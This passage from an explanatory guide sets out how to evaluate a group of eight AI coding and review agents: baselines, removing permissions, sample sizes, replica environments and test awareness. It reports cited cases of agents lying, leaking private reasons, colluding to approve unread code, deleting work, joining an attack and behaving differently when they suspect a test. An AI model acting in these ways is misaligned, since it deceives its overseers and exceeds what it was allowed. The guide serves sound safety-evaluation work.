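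However, the researchers had removed the agents' honest options. They told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else and took the only possible substitute off the project. That is a sensible way to study a dilemma, but it probably overstates how often agents would lie at work. The bookkeeping company should keep its agents' usual options available, such as asking a person to postpone the release.

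The Slack experiment is also a reason to use the company's exact instructions. Agents revealed the private reason in about 71% of cases when their prompt didn't mention confidentiality, 29% with a moderate instruction to keep it confidential, and 1% with a strong one.

Some important pressures are rare, such as a reviewer going offline just before a release. The evaluator can cause these instead of waiting for them. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, delaying its answers or corrupting a handover, then measuring whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The evaluator then needs to multiply the measured failure rate by how often the pressure occurs in deployment. If a reviewer goes offline in 5% of weeks, and the group merges unread code in 20% of the runs where the evaluator takes the reviewer offline, the company should expect unread code to be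 merged for this reason in 1% of weeks (0.05 × 0.2).

### Deciding in advance what counts

An evaluator who reads the logs before choosing definitions can find a norm in almost any group. For the bookkeeping company, the definitions might look like this:

| | What the evaluator counts | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Reviewers approve at least 60% of changes unread in the last four hours, and other agents object when a reviewer takes longer | Each reviewer would do the same alone |
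| Collusion | A reviewer passes one coding agent's changes unread and gets easier work from it in return | That agent's changes are simpler than the others' |
| Cascade | Agents that have read a planted false note act on it more often than agents that haven't | The agents reached the same conclusion from the tickets |

The evaluator also needs to define "unread". They can tell from the log if a reviewer never opened a changed file, but not whether a reviewer who opened it paid attention. To test this, they can add ten changes with faults that a careful reviewer would find and count how many the reviewers approve. For collusion, they can use coalition advantage to check whether the pair gained at the other agents' expense.

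Planted events are usually the easiest to judge. In one version of the Slack experiment, a colleague's meeting request gave an agent an excuse to miss its employee's first meeting with the unwanted colleague. The model judge only had to check whether the agent cited the request. In a control without the private preference, agents treated the request as non-binding and did not cite it. In the repository, the planted note could be a claim that the payment tests are unreliable. If the logs record which agents read the note and which of them then ignored a failing payment test, the evaluator can also estimate the reproduction number.

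A model judge will still have to label some messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of messages from the same group of agents, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the models or the judge change. The judge's input also shouldn't reveal which condition a log comes from.

### Recording actions and system state

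The action log should contain every command, message and approval, and every file each agent reads. The evaluator should also save the state of the system every few minutes, including the repository, tickets, accounts, memory files and list of running programs. Both records should go to storage that the agents can't change.

If a reviewing agent writes that it has checked a change, the log shows whether the agent opened the files, and the saved repository shows whether the change reached the main branch. To test whether the log is complete, evaluators can trace a random sample of merges back to the agents that made them, much as Wijk and colleagues traced messages.

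### The comparisons

The evaluation needs four kinds of run:

1. One agent does a share of the work alone, with all the permissions that the work requires.
2. All eight agents work at the same time without contact, each on its own copy of the repository.
3. All eight work together, as they do in deployment.
4. The evaluator removes one permission and repeats the runs with and without contact, then restores it and removes another.

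Comparing the group with a single agent shows whether using a group improves the work. The single agent is a poor baseline for misbehavior, because a larger group has more chances to misbehave. If each agent has a 5% chance of deleting something it shouldn't, eight agents that never interact will make at least one such deletion in 34% of runs (1 − 0.95⁸). Comparing that with the single agent's 5% would wrongly suggest that interaction has a strong effect.

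The group without contact avoids this mistake, but its reviewers would otherwise have nothing to review, so the evaluator gives them changes that coding agents wrote in isolation. The ten faulty changes give the fairest comparison because they are identical in every condition.

The agents without contact must also do as much work as the others. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) show why in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, where they gave groups of eight copies of one model private briefings about a budget and let them discuss it for 30 rounds. Before and after, each agent answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Answers moved by an average of 1.68 points, summed over five traits, compared with 0.76 for agents that read the briefings but never talked.

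Other agents wrote as much text alone, and their answers moved by 1.45 points. About three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction (0.69 of 0.92 points) therefore appeared without interaction. The remaining 0.23 was too small to distinguish from chance, and a second scenario gave a similar result. The title's claim about social interaction is stronger than this control supports. In the repository test, a group without contact that sat idle could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

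#### Removing a permission

Suppose the company removes the coding agents' right to merge, so that a person has to merge each change after a reviewer approves it. These invented figures show the average share of faulty changes that reviewers approve:

| | No contact | Contact | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can merge | 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| Only a person can merge | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
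| Effect of the permission | 2 points | 20 points | **18 points** |

Contact raises the share by 24 points when agents can merge and by 6 points when they can't. The 18-point difference is the part of the effect that requires both contact and permission to merge. Perhaps the reviewers see that the others merge whatever they approve and start to treat approval as a formality.

A simple before-and-after test would have shown a 20-point drop, from 34% to 14%, including 2 points that have nothing to do with the group. That error is small, but if the permission had the same effect on isolated agents, the whole drop would come from the individual agents, and changing how they communicate would not help.

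The outcome must be something the agents can still cause after losing the permission. If the evaluator counted merges by agents, removing the right to merge would reduce the count to zero, and the company would learn nothing from the result.

Removing one permission at a time can also make a dangerous permission look harmless. If agents can write both shared notes and ticket comments, they may move their conversation to the tickets when they lose permission to write notes. Removing either permission alone would then change nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that neither channel matters. The tests of effective permissions should reveal such substitutes, and the evaluator should remove them together in at least one condition.

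Adding or removing a permission may change more than intended. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their secret channel gave agents both secrecy and more room to communicate, so they can't fully separate the two effects. Similarly, removing the shared notes takes away each agent's place to keep its own notes as well as one way to reach the others. A better comparison would let each agent keep notes that only it can read.

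### How many runs are enough?

Suppose no agent deletes another agent's work in any of 30 runs. If deletions happened in 10% of runs, 30 clean runs would still occur 0.9³⁰, or 4%, of the time. By the rule of three, after *n* runs without an event, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 paper. With one release a week, a 10% rate would mean about five deletions a year. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 clean runs.

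The rule also assumes that the evaluation detects every event. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here means runs where the evaluator secretly instructs an agent to misbehave. If the logs and the judge detect only half of these cases, 30 clean runs count as 15, and the limit doubles to 20%. Even 20% may be too low, because an agent told to misbehave may do so more openly, and so be easier to catch, than one that misbehaves on its own.

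Eight agents in 30 runs are not 240 independent cases. The design effect measures how much information the dependence within a run costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of agents in a run and ρ is the within-run correlation. ρ is 0 if one agent's conduct doesn't help predict the others' and 1 if all eight always behave alike. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 240 agents provide about as much information as 240/4.5, or 53, independent ones.

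Measured correlations have been lower. Zheng and colleagues found values from −0.079 to 0.129 in their groups. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values from 0.082 to 0.155 between agent sessions in the same real repository. At the highest of these values, the 240 agents would provide as much information as about 115 independent agents. But neither study measured agents copying misconduct. When over 90% of the agents on OpenAI's improvised board joined the attack, the correlation was probably much higher than in an ordinary week.

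Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into formulas meant for an actual count of independent trials, so the company can't divide three by 53 and claim a limit of 6%. The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each run, such as the share of faulty changes approved, and treat the run as a single observation, so that nobody has to guess the correlation.

With too few runs, even a large difference between conditions can't produce a convincing result. A two-sided permutation test reassigns the runs to the two conditions in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs in each condition there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. In one of Zheng and colleagues' extra comparisons, the drift was 1.7 points larger in one condition, but the p-value was 0.10, the lowest the test could give.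 With four runs in each condition the minimum is 0.03.

Measuring the difference between differences as precisely as a simple difference between two cells takes twice as many runs in each cell, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. If the share of faulty changes approved typically varies by 20 points between runs, 30 runs per cell give the 18-point result a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points.

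Testing several permissions also makes false alarms more likely. If none of five removals has an effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 23%. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which compares software interfaces for agents, handles this with Holm's correction, under which the smallest of five p-values must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they looked at the combined results. They had only eight groups of tasks for comparing effects between models, so they used that comparison to interpret their findings, not to confirm a claim. A company with few runs should be just as cautious when it compares effects.

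### Replicas or real services?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* proposes four stages: simplified simulations, tests in a realistic sandbox, a small supervised pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. Results that don't fit those of the previous stage are a reason to stop and investigate. People usually watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the final system, which can hide problems between agents.

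The best argument for using real services early is that people building a replica can't reproduce permissions they don't know about. OpenAI's agents communicated through an internal service that was meant to supply software. A replica built from that service's documentation might not have let agents leave messages for one another, and the agents would then have looked safe in the test.

But live agents can email a real customer or publish a harmful package, affecting people outside the company who never agreed to take part. Even after thirty harmless runs, the chance of harm in the next one could still be 10%. The risks to these people could therefore outweigh the benefits to them, even if the live test is well designed.

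The company can get most of the benefit of real services without running the agents on them. It should build the replica by copying the running systems, including their flaws, rather than working from a description. The script that tests permissions can also make harmless attempts on the live system and compare the responses with the replica's. The agents should stay in the replica, and each run should have its own package service, which the evaluator erases afterwards so that agents in one run can't leave messages for agents in another.

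The Gradient Institute report suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of three, 2% in the simulation would become 6% in deployment. The factor is mostly a guess, though, and a failure rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. It would be safer to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. With the same factor of three, 30 clean runs would then give a possible rate of 30%. That is probably too high, but it would stop the company from skipping the pilot because of 30 clean runs.

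### When agents suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can make agents more reckless as well as more careful. Taraz and colleagues cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. The agents explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet. An agent that deletes a branch because it thinks nothing is real might be more careful in deployment, or it might make the same mistake there.

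It is hard to identify agents that suspect they are being tested, especially when they are doing programming work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a keyword search of 1,680 samples for signs of this awareness. Most of the matches were ordinary task language, such as a description of a program that evaluates reports. The search could not detect suspicions that an agent never expressed or that were in encrypted reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a model judge with a graded scale and instructs it that the word "test" isn't always a sign of awareness. In the bookkeeping company, agents will run software tests all day, so the judge needs examples from that kind of work.

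Suspicion of being tested can also spread within a group. If one agent posts "this looks like an evaluation" and seven others read it, the evaluator may find eight suspicious agents even though only one became suspicious independently. The log should therefore show which agent raised the suspicion first and which agents had read its message before expressing the same view.

Discarding every run in which an agent suspects it is being tested can bias the result. The agents that notice odd details may also be the most careful reviewers, so the remaining runs could make the group look worse than it is. If agents become suspicious mainly when something tempts them to misbehave, discarding those runs could instead make the group look better. The main result should include every run, with a separate figure for runs in which no agent expressed suspicion.

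It would also help to make one reviewer suspicious on purpose by telling it, in some extra runs, that it is in a test. If only that reviewer becomes more careful, the effect is limited to that agent. If all eight become more careful after it posts a message, a single suspicious agent could spoil an ordinary run too. Nakamura and colleagues relied on realistic, interactive tasks to keep awareness of being tested low. This is worth doing, but they did not measure awareness, so nobody can tell whether it worked.

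### Two developers' models in one group

The company uses models from both Alder and Birch, so a test with only Alder's models would not represent it. But mixed groups make results harder to explain. All the reviewers are Birch models, so if they approve faulty code, the cause could be the Birch models or the job of reviewing. Rerunning the test with the jobs swapped, or with groups that each use only one model, would separate these explanations.

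Developers of closed models generally don't show customers the models' full reasoning, so the company may be able to read only summaries. Neither developer alone can supply all the missing reasoning, because each can see only its own models' reasoning. The company should therefore base its main results on actions and system state, which it can record for all eight agents.

The 30 runs can support conclusions about this particular mix of Alder and Birch, but not about mixed groups in general. To generalise across models in their market study, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treated the six model combinations, rather than the 90 runs per condition, as the units of analysis. With six pairs of results, even a perfectly consistent effect gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. A researcher who wants to make claims about mixed groups therefore learns more from testing new combinations than from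 repeating the same one.

### Long runs or many runs?

Short runs can miss habits that take time to form. In one of the simulated towns, the judge flagged no deception until the tenth day, and a twelve-hour run could easily miss a reviewing norm that develops over several releases. But long runs use up the budget quickly. Thirty twelve-hour runs with eight agents take 2,880 agent-hours, the same as three five-day runs. With only three runs in each condition, no difference could reach the usual level of significance.

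A compromise is to let a few groups work for weeks, save everything, and start many short runs from the saved states. The agents then begin with established memories and a shared history. Runs from the same state are not independent, so ten saved states with three runs each are better than one state with 30 runs. The analysis should also group the runs by starting state, much as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* groups sessions by repository.

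Money is a smaller obstacle than time. Testing the unchanged group and five permissions, each with and without contact, requires twelve conditions and 360 runs. If each agent used as many tokens as the agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws, a run would use 4.8 million tokens. At the prices quoted earlier for Fable 5.2, the 360 runs would cost about $14,000 to $69,000. Nakamura and colleagues spent about $2,000 on their study, but most of their agents talked briefly and then made a single decision.

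A company with a smaller budget should reduce the number of permissions it tests before it reduces the number of runs. It could start with the permission it could most easily do without. If removing the right to merge would cause little disruption, even weak evidence that removing it prevents approvals of unread changes would be worth acting on.

### After the permissions change

Suppose that, a month after the test, the company lets the ticket agents run commands. According to the Gradient Institute report, adding a tool to an agent makes it a different agent, and any agent with a software update needs testing again. Applied strictly, this rule would make most results obsolete within weeks. Reid and colleagues add that the agents and the links between them may change during deployment, so it can be unclear which system the company should test.

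Even if removing a permission changed nothing in the earlier comparisons, it is risky to assume that widening it slightly is safe, because permissions can combine. The right to run commands might have made no difference while the ticket agents had no access to the repository, but it could matter a great deal once they do.

The company could instead decide how much to retest based on the size of the change. The script that tests permissions uses few enough resources to run after every update. If it finds no new outcomes the agents can cause, and the models and instructions are the same, the old results probably still apply. If it finds a new way for the agents to cause harm, such as a ticket agent now being able to change code, the company should repeat the full comparison for that permission before granting it in the live system.

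For a new model version, ten runs of the group with the agents in contact would be a reasonable first check. Ten clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%, so this check would detect only a large deterioration. The company could extend the test to 30 runs before giving the new model permission to merge.
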